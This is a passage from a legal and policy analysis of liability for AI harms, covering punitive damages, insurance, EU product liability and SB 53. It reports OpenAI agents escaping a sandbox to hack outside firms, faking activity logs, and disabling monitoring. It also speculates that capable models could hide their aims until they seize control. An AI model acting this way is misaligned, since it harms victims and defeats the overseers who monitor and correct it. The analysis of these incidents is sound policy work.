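The ratio is not an absolute limit, and judges can sometimes consider harm that nearly happened. In 1993 the Supreme Court let a $10 million award stand against a company that had caused a $19,000 loss, partly because its scheme could have cost the claimant millions. But *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) makes this precedent much less useful to Weil, because nearly all the harm in his calculation would fall on people outside the lawsuit. A smoker's widow had won $79.5 million in punitive damages, and the court held that a jury may not punish a company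 for injuring anyone who isn't a party to the case. It added that the potential harm in its earlier cases was harm to the claimant.

Weil answers that a statute could warn developers in advance. This is a good reply to *Gore*, where the Court stressed that companies need fair notice of how severely a state may punish them. It's less convincing against *Williams*, where the Court also worried that a company can't defend itself against claims by people who are not part of the case.

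A legislature could try to avoid the problem by making the money a civil penalty payable to the state. Weil already accepts that claimants need not receive all of it. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, so a $90 billion penalty might still be unconstitutional. But the state could penalise the decision to run the risk, whether or not anyone was hurt, so it would not have to base an enormous award on a small injury.

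Another obstacle is that ordinary tort law generally reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Weil thinks claimants will seldom be able to prove either. Ramakrishnan is more optimistic, noting that the modern standard includes consciously disregarding a known and substantial risk. In Ramakrishnan's view, a developer that defended a release by saying it could not reduce the danger would invite a punitive award. Developers that have publicly warned of catastrophe are especially exposed to this argument. Even a claimant who proved recklessness, however, would get only an ordinary punitive award. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that no court has based punitive damages on a catastrophe that did not occur.

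Weil also says that courts could not make this change for AI alone and would have to change punitive damages for every kind of defendant. The reform would therefore be technology-neutral but also large. Weil considers legislation more likely, but admits that legislatures almost always change tort law to limit liability.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) gives some idea of the political difficulty. Over three rounds of questions for RAND, 24 American experts became more sceptical about the feasibility of most of the 11 kinds of measure they considered. They thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. But they answered in January and February 2025, before AI agents had broken into outside companies and government websites, so some may since have changed their minds.

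### Near misses and developers who doubt the danger

An accident can reveal a serious danger without injuring anybody, in which case *C*ₚ is zero and so is the award. For example, if something like the Medicare break-in happened in the United States, the victim would have little to claim in negligence.

Weil concedes that the proposal works badly if developers expect few accidents of the right kind. The events of 2026 suggest that small losses of control are fairly common, since California alleges more than 80 at OpenAI alone. But few of them seem to give anyone a good claim for damages. Neither California nor LASST is seeking damages over the Hugging Face break-in.

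Weil replies that developers don't need to see many awards, or even one, as long as they expect to pay if an accident happens. Weil also expects some dangerous systems to reveal that they are dangerous, perhaps because they pursue a narrow goal regardless of whether anyone catches them, or because they try to seize control and fail. That is plausible for moderately capable systems, but a more capable one might hide its aims until it no longer had to. The prospect of a $90 billion award would also give a developer a strong reason to keep quiet about a near miss.

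Developers who think catastrophe is impossible are a separate problem. In the interview, Weil's example was Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, dismissed existential risk. Such a company would still have some reason to be careful, because the award would depend on the jury's estimate of the risk, not the company's. But if it also thought the smaller accident could not happen, the threat of damages would not affect its behavior. RAND's primer similarly warns that tort law can't easily deal with developers who discount serious risks because of unusual views.

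Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that liability works even when people disagree about AI risk, because courts decide what a company owes only after somebody has been hurt. This is true of compensation, since the court can measure an injury that has already happened. But a jury setting punitive damages for a catastrophe that did not happen has to decide how great the risk was, which experts disagree about.

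### Would anyone insure a frontier developer?

Weil's main answer to developers who doubt the risk is compulsory insurance. A developer would need more cover as its models became more dangerous, and could not deploy a model unless it found an insurer or enough capital of its own. The insurer would lose money if it underestimated the danger, so it should be more cautious than an optimistic developer. Courts can't impose this requirement, so a legislature would have to. Weil was still proposing it in February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk on the subject.

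An insurer's potential loss is limited too. Weil said in 2024 that policies tended to stop at about $10 billion, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* uses about $20 billion as an amount insurers could feasibly cover. An insurer with a $20 billion policy loses the same amount whether the catastrophe costs $1 trillion or $10 trillion. For a 1-in-1,000 risk, it would charge about $20 million plus expenses, although the expected harm in the original example is $10 billion. Insurance should therefore make developers more careful about accidents up to the policy limit, but it does much less to prevent harm beyond it.

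It may also fit poorly with punitive damages. California does not allow insurers to pay punitive damages on a policyholder's behalf, because the policyholder would then escape the punishment. Unless California changed that rule, the insurer would have little financial reason to worry about the $90 billion award.

The insurance market is cautious even about ordinary uses of AI. Jergler reported in July that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Rosanes counted 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August (*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, 2026). State-licensed insurers offered no replacement cover. By September, thousands of general liability policies included a standard exclusion drafted by ISO, which writes model policies for American insurers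 (Rosanes, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, 2026). Lucas found in November that exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, and that most customers hadn't checked theirs (*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, 2026).

Other policies don't mention AI. Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026) describes a divided market in which this silence could lead to disputed claims, and Lyons's *Arising Out of AI?* (2026) expects disputes over the new exclusions too. Some insurers do sell cover. Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) notes that major insurers have been piloting policies for losses from chatbots' false statements, where the victim is fairly easy to identify and the loss fairly easy to measure.

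Most of this evidence concerns businesses that use AI, not companies that train frontier systems, and an exclusion in a contractor's policy is weak evidence of what a specialist insurer might offer OpenAI. But insurers that are reluctant to cover a contractor's chatbot seem unlikely to want to cover unlimited liability for loss of control. If they refused, a compulsory insurance law would effectively ban any developer that could not self-insure.

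### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst accident a reactor might have. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large American reactor must carry private insurance, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what further help to give the victims.

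*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) would adapt this model for frontier AI. Only developers would be liable for defined catastrophes, and their liability would be strict but capped. Having one possible defendant would reduce litigation and allow insurers to offer more cover. A cap might make developers less careful, but the paper argues that bankruptcy limits liability anyway. Japan offers some support for this argument. Its law made the operator of the Fukushima plant liable without limit, but after the 2011 accident the government had to rescue the company so that it could keep paying compensation.

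The effect of a liability cap depends on the developer's wealth. For a company worth $1 trillion, a $16 billion cap would cut the company's expected cost from a 1-in-1,000 catastrophe from $1 billion to $16 million. Weil rejects the nuclear model mainly because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, whereas regulators know how to make reactors safe. On this view, a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing the catastrophe.

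Another proposal would also share payments, making frontier developers collectively cover damages that the responsible company can't pay. Lawfare published a version of this plan, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) explains how it would divide the payments. Riskier companies would pay more, much as riskier banks pay more to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The formula might use computing power and AI revenue, which are easy to obtain but track a company's size better than its care. Weil says that shared liability in general increases the harm companies can pay for by less than a factor of ten. After an AI catastrophe, all the contributors might also lose much of their value at once.

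*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government instead insure the risks that private companies can't, charging each developer a premium based on its risk. Tran questions whether taxpayers should underwrite a private technology without a clear public benefit, and premiums would partly address that objection. Governments could not pay for human extinction either, but developers would pay premiums before any harm occurred, so collecting them would not depend on anyone surviving to sue. To set the premiums, officials would have to examine each developer's models and precautions, which would take much the same information as licensing frontier systems.

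## The European Union's revised product liability law

Proposals modelled on nuclear power would cap what an AI developer owes after a catastrophe. The European Union (EU) used to allow a similar cap for defective products. Its 1985 product liability directive let a country set a cap of €70 million or more on a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, but *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces that directive and forbids such caps. The new directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

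With the adopted *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the European Union's legislators tried to repair general law so that it works for AI without a separate AI liability statute. None of the directive's articles mentions artificial intelligence, but legislators plainly had it in mind, because several of the opening recitals discuss AI systems. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that guide courts without binding them.

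### Software as a product

As before, a manufacturer is liable without fault if a defect in its product causes harm. The new directive counts all software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, so AI developers count as manufacturers. American courts have not yet settled whether software is a product.

Information, however, is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a product liability claim by a reader of an Austrian newspaper, which had mistakenly advised people to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer could cite that case. The injured user could reply that the chatbot composed the advice for one person in answer to a question, which seems closer to software performing its function than to a newspaper column. The user probably has the better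 argument, but no court has decided this under the new rules.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. Unlike in many American states, claimants don't have to propose a safer design. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to a recital, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour does harm, so a developer can't disclaim responsibility for an AI agent's decision because it was unexpected.

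Manufacturers could previously escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. They can no longer do so if the defect comes from software, or a missing safety update, that was still under their control. A developer that runs a model on its own computers keeps that control for as long as the service lasts.

### Disclosure and presumptions

Claimants in much of Europe have had few ways to obtain a company's internal documents. Under the directive, once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must stay within reasonable limits and protect trade secrets. According to the recitals, the evidence can include new documents that the defendant compiles from information it already holds. A court might therefore order a developer to count how often its chatbot gave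 similar answers to other users. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

Courts also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, they presume that the defect caused the harm.

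The most important presumption for AI covers cases that are too complex to prove in the usual way. If a claimant faces "excessive difficulties" even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that each one presumed is likely. The recitals list machine learning as an example of complexity, and under them a claimant should not have to explain how an AI system works to show that the case is difficult. The developer can still rebut the presumption.

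Suppose a court normally requires 90 per cent certainty. The evidence suggests a 60 per cent chance that a chatbot was defective and a 60 per cent chance that the defect, if it existed, caused the user's injury. Under the usual standard, the user loses on both points. If the court treats 60 per cent as "likely" and presumes both, the user wins unless the developer produces better evidence, even though the chance that a defect caused the injury is only 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6). The directive doesn't define "likely", and judges who notice this result may require a higher probability.

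### Twenty-seven national laws

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws implementing the directive. According to a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October, according to a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria closed its public consultation on 12 November, but Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

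These delays matter because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If a new chatbot injures someone in Austria before the country legislates, that person would have to rely on the old national law or sue Austria for the delay. Judges must read the old law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. Older products also stay under the 1985 rules until someone substantially modifies them, though a major update to an AI model could count as doing so.

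The directive generally bars EU countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules, but national versions already differ. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals set a lower threshold than the directive's "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with it. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark would let courts make defendants create new documents, while Finland would limit orders to existing evidence and would not back them with fines.

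### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance or its competitors'.

The Court of Justice held in 1997 that knowledge counts only if it was accessible. Its Advocate General suggested that a study published only in Chinese, in a local journal in Manchuria, might not be. Much of the best knowledge about frontier systems is in a few companies' internal reports, which are even less accessible. If one developer discovers a dangerous behaviour and keeps it secret, its competitors may still be able to use the defence, though the developer itself could hardly argue that the behaviour was undiscoverable.

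The defence matters most for behaviour that nobody has seen before, where its success depends on how specifically a court describes the defect. In 2001, for example, an English court applying the EU rules rejected the defence against claims from people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. For part of the period no test could show which donations carried the virus, but doctors knew that some did, and the judge ruled out the defence because the risk itself was known. In 1999 a Dutch court had accepted the defence after a patient caught HIV from a donation that the available tests could not identify as infected.

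A frontier developer may be in much the same position as the blood services. It knows that agents sometimes break rules to finish a task, but it may have no test for whether a particular model will do so in some new way. It would be liable under the English approach but might not be under the Dutch one. The English approach fits the recital on unexpected behaviour better, because under the Dutch approach the defence would excuse much of the behaviour that the recital makes manufacturers liable for.

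As in negligence, the first victims of a new kind of failure are the most likely to lose their claims, though here the developer has the burden of proof. The defence also weakens quickly. Suppose a developer releases a model in January, researchers publish a flaw in March, and the model injures someone in May. If the developer could have updated the model, it probably can't rely on what people knew in January.

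Countries may keep existing rules that exclude the defence, and Finland is doing so. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that have chosen to keep the defence, including Germany and the Netherlands, in some cases with exceptions. A country can add a new exception only for specific categories of products, and must show that it is proportionate and serves the public interest. Germany already has an exception for genetic engineering. It could propose another for frontier systems, which would add an AI-specific rule to a general law.

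### Three claims under the new rules

The table applies the directive's basic conditions to three victims, assuming that the national law is in force.

| | User injured by a chatbot | Company hacked by an agent under test | Patient hurt in an attack that a model assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the victim claim? | Yes | No, only individuals can | Yes |
| Do the losses count? | Yes, including medically recognised psychological harm | No, if the company used the property and data only for work | Yes, for physical injury |
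| Was the product on the market? | Yes | Usually not | Yes, if the developer supplied it commercially in the EU |

The chatbot user has the strongest claim. Terms of service can't exclude the developer's liability, although a court may reduce the damages if the user was also at fault. If the user dies, relatives can claim as far as national law allows. A developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the danger of a chatbot encouraging suicide, because American families have been suing over it since 2024. But the directive gives nothing to a user whose shopping agent wastes their savings. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money.

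The hacked company meets none of the tests. A freelance photographer whose laptop the same agent ruined could claim for it, because the directive covers an individual's property if they use it partly for private purposes. The photographer could also claim for family pictures that no backup could restore, but not for any data used even partly for work.

The photographer would also have to show that the agent was on the market or, if nobody had sold it, that it had been "put into service", meaning first used commercially in the EU. The directive treats a company that makes a product for its own use as a manufacturer, so a developer testing an unreleased agent in Paris might be liable. The developer could reply that the recitals give lifts, machinery and medical devices as examples, and that running an experiment is not the same as putting a lift into service. If the test took place in San Francisco,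 the photographer would have to argue that an agent is used in the EU when it runs commands on a European computer. That argument seems weak.

One of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. But OpenAI was running it without the usual safeguards, and could argue that no customer had received the product in that form.

A gang might use a public model to find a flaw in a hospital's network and shut down a patient's ventilator. The directive does not let a court reduce a manufacturer's liability because a third party contributed to the harm. This rule is simpler than the American rules on intervening crimes, but it applies only if the model was defective. The recitals give the example of a criminal who exploits a vulnerability in the defective product, which fits the hospital's software better than the model. The developer would argue that misuse does not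 make a model defective, just as a stabbing does not make a kitchen knife defective. The patient could answer that the public has a right to expect a model's safeguards to work, particularly if the developer advertised them.

Causation would again depend on how much the gang needed the model. Unless the model more than doubled the gang's chance of success, the gang would probably have succeeded without it. The presumption should not help the patient in that case, because the patient cannot show that a causal link is likely.

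If a developer is based outside the EU, the directive lets an injured patient claim against an importer or authorised representative in the EU. But it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The directive might still cover a company that gives away a model to attract paying customers, but it probably would not cover a university that gives one away.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

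The hacked company would have to sue under national law and would usually have to prove fault. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to make such claims easier. Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes it as intended to complete Europe's rules on AI.

Companies could have used this directive as well as individuals. It would have left each country to decide what counted as fault and which losses to compensate, but it would have changed two rules of evidence. Courts could have ordered disclosure about AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk, even before the claimant sued. They would also have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's behaviour if the claimant showed three things:

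- The defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the system did.
- The system's behaviour had caused the damage.

For systems outside the high-risk class, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought causation excessively difficult to prove.

These changes would have helped only a little after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents were responsible, so the harder questions are whether it was careless and whether the law compensates the loss. French courts generally compensate purely financial loss caused by fault, while German courts usually do not, and the proposal would not have changed that. A hacking agent under test would probably not have counted as high-risk, so the disclosure rule would not have applied.

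The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, and formally did so in October. It saw "no foreseeable agreement", as quoted in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive*, and was also under pressure to simplify digital regulation. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* reports that the Parliament's consumer protection committee had called the directive premature and unnecessary.

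Opponents of the AI liability directive thought existing law was enough. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* quotes a Liberal member of the European Parliament who had heard from many stakeholders that there was "no known case" that existing law failed to cover. Axel Voss, the centre-right member in charge of the directive, replied that companies faced 27 different liability laws and would benefit from a common one. One of Voss's staff added that the directive would not have required companies to change how they design their systems.

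Voss and the Socialist Brando Benifei later asked the Commission to revive the proposal in updated form, as Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* reports. The agent break-ins of summer 2026 strengthened their case, because a German company in Hugging Face's position might be unable to recover its investigation costs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a parliamentary debate in October 2026 in which Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover testing and development, which would help the hacked company more than the old proposal would. Sam Altman has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

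Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, said that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also considers the Act sufficient for the risks from autonomous agents. The Act may prevent some break-ins. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models that violate it, but a fine would not compensate a company that an agent had hacked.

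## Laws written for frontier developers

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are among several attempts to make frontier developers take precautions before anyone gets hurt. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. These laws are the main alternative to relying on general law, and the break-ins of 2026 also tested them.

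### What the laws require in advance

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers of these models that, together with affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risk, what precautions they take and how they respond to incidents. The law does not set a minimum level of safety or specify which precautions are adequate.

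A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition therefore covers dangerous capabilities, agentic misbehaviour and loss of control, but only when they could cause harm on that scale.

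Before releasing a model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. After discovering a "critical safety incident", it has 15 days to tell the office, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

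New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments bring the Act into line with California's law and let the state's financial regulator write and enforce rules. New York can therefore fill some gaps without new legislation. Developers there will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

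The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can add other similarly capable models. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out the details.

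California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
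| Must developers evaluate models? | As their own frameworks provide | As their own frameworks provide | Yes |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
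| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

None of these laws gives a hacked company a right to compensation. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, although employees can sue if a developer punishes them for reporting a danger. A victim who sues under general law could still use a violation as evidence of carelessness in the United States or as grounds for presuming a defect in the EU.

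### The break-in that nobody had to report

On 10 August 2026 Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
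- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody was injured at Hugging Face and the damage was far below $1 billion, so OpenAI had to report the break-in only if it met every condition of the rule on deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, that the break-in arguably did not. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this. The hardest condition to meet was the increase in catastrophic risk, because the incident was far from causing mass injury.

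The evidence of deception is stronger now because METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, as Mission Local notes. It's also reasonable to think that a joint attack by hundreds of agents on a real company demonstrates a greater risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. Snow's office evidently read the law more narrowly. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another explanation, that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law excludes only deception that a test was designed to elicit, and OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking.

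The Medicare break-in is an easier case. SB 53 did not require a report because the agent injured nobody and, as far as anyone has reported, did not deceive OpenAI. A later disclosure fits the rule on deception better. Boone reports that in October OpenAI said it had discovered that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. California would still have to show that the agents acted deceptively and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

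Legislators narrowed the definition on purpose. A California Assembly committee analysis lists an amendment to the bill that limited some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". New York and Illinois copied the definition, so a similar break-in in 2027 might not be reportable in New York either. Arnold and Llerena object that governments would already know about an incident that had killed people. They also point out that a report has to include little more than a date and a short description.

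Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the break-in, and he is probably right. Its definition of a safety incident included any action a model took on its own, without a user's request, that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits, and the auditors might have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment before July.

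The EU defines a serious incident more broadly than California does. Its definition includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, including the right to data protection. The code of practice also asks companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. An intrusion that injured nobody could therefore be reportable in the EU, particularly if the agents opened personal records.

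### Rules for models still inside the company

The main difficulty in Europe is that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers the research model it used in the hacking test, which it never meant to release, but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Whether the Act covers the agents might therefore depend on which model they ran on, even though the harm to the victim would be the same.

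SB 53 deals with internal work more directly. A developer's framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But the law sets no minimum standard for risk assessments, so a developer could do them badly and still send a summary. Arnold and Llerena warn that such rules may encourage companies to assess less. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

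Requiring more evaluation would not solve the problem by itself. OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was measuring their ability to hack, which is the sort of evaluation that safety laws are meant to encourage. A law that requires these tests also needs to address where and how developers run them.

### Why California sued under general law

California had had SB 53, its law on frontier developers, for almost a year when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November. He relied on unfair competition and public nuisance law instead, most likely because of what SB 53 forbids and what a court can order under it.

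In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), which announced the suit, Bonta accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards. SB 53 has no general rule against that, but it forbids a company to ignore its own framework or to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI lacked monitoring that its framework required, which looks like a violation of SB 53, but most of the complaint is about intrusions that were not catastrophic. SB 53 also excuses statements a company made reasonably and in good faith, whereas a misleading statement can violate the Unfair Competition Law even if the company believed it.

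Bonta wants a judge to impose penalties, change how OpenAI tests its models, and take away profits, while SB 53 offers a civil penalty. The size of the penalties does not explain his choice of the Unfair Competition Law over SB 53. At $2,500 per violation, it would take 400 violations of that law to match one maximum penalty under SB 53.

The state may also have wanted to avoid a first lawsuit over an untested statute. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was complying, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

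This is good evidence for the modest version of the claim for existing law, because the state found general law more useful than its own AI statute, SB 53. It is weaker evidence for the ambitious version, since SB 53 was less useful partly because legislators had removed the provisions that would have applied, and no court has yet accepted Bonta's nuisance theory.

### Capable models below the threshold

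The strongest objection to specific rules is that they can fail to cover the systems they were meant for, even when legislators choose those systems carefully. Legislators in California and New York used training computation as a rough sign of danger. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He was discussing how developers might jointly slow down, but the disclosure matters at least as much for these statutes.

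Anthropic has probably trained at least one model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which would make it a frontier developer under SB 53. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, notes that Kaplan's figure includes the later stages of training, and a commenter there guesses that Anthropic's largest models exceed the threshold. Even so, SB 53's duties to publish assessments and report incidents apply only to models above the threshold. For less heavily trained models, the law "encourages" incident reports but does not require them. If one of those models broke into a hospital's computers and a patient died as a result, Anthropic would not have to tell the Office of Emergency Services.

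The objection is older than Kaplan's disclosure. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points to OpenAI's o1, which appeared shortly after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI had improved it mainly by training it to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, though it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Such models also perform better when given more time to think, and a threshold based on training does not count that computation.

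Even the total computation used in training is hard to define. Developers often use one model to write training data for another, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the computation used to write that data should count, and whether failed training runs should. Either answer could move a model across the legal threshold, so a company has a reason to choose the answer that keeps its model just below it.

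Efficiency gains make a fixed threshold worse over time. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, the computation needed for a given ability after *t* months is

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/16),

where *C*₀ is the amount needed at the start. A model that needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations when SB 53 took effect would need only 10²⁶ by May 2027, and after that a developer could match it without training a frontier model in the law's sense. Meanwhile the law would still cover older and less capable models that had used more computation.

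Legislators expected some of this and required California's technology department to review the thresholds every year from 2027, though the legislature would still have to adopt any change (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California could also copy the EU's lower threshold, which probably covers many of the Claude models that SB 53 misses. But that would cover more companies whose models are nowhere near the frontier, and efficiency gains would gradually make the new threshold less effective too. The Commission's power to designate a capable model is a better safeguard, provided officials can find out what the model can do.

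A better technical measure would be hard to find. Developers have discussed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but points out that it is unaffected by the reinforcement learning that follows, when models learn skills such as writing code. A limit based on loss could therefore miss the kind of improvement that made o1 so capable.

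Defenders of existing law predicted that rules tied to a fixed amount of computation would soon go out of date. California's rules were out of date for one leading developer within a year, according to Kaplan. General law has no computation threshold, so the number of operations used to train a model would not matter to a court hearing a negligence claim.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that this problem comes from regulating models, not from writing rules for frontier AI. They would regulate large developers as companies, as American law does with banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly. A statute might apply to any company that spends more than a fixed amount each year on AI research or computation. It would then cover everything those companies do, including tests of small models and models they never release.

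A law could, for example, apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year. A company spending several billion could not avoid the law by training a model more efficiently, and regulators would not have to audit each training run to find out whether the law applied. SB 53 already has a revenue test for companies, so legislators could keep that test and drop the one for models. Australia's planned law also seems likely to apply to companies.

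This approach can miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by starting from a larger model that someone else has published. SB 53 states that smaller companies' models may pose a catastrophic risk in future and that legislators may need to act again. But spending is probably a better guide than training computation to who is working at the frontier, and it lets regulators see dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure.

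But covering the whole company would not make the Hugging Face break-in reportable, because the definition of an incident would stay the same. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or weak security. To limit the burden, they would let companies report less urgent incidents periodically. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, agrees that California must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents, but defends the law as a first step that produces evidence for later rules.

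In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Proposals in Congress

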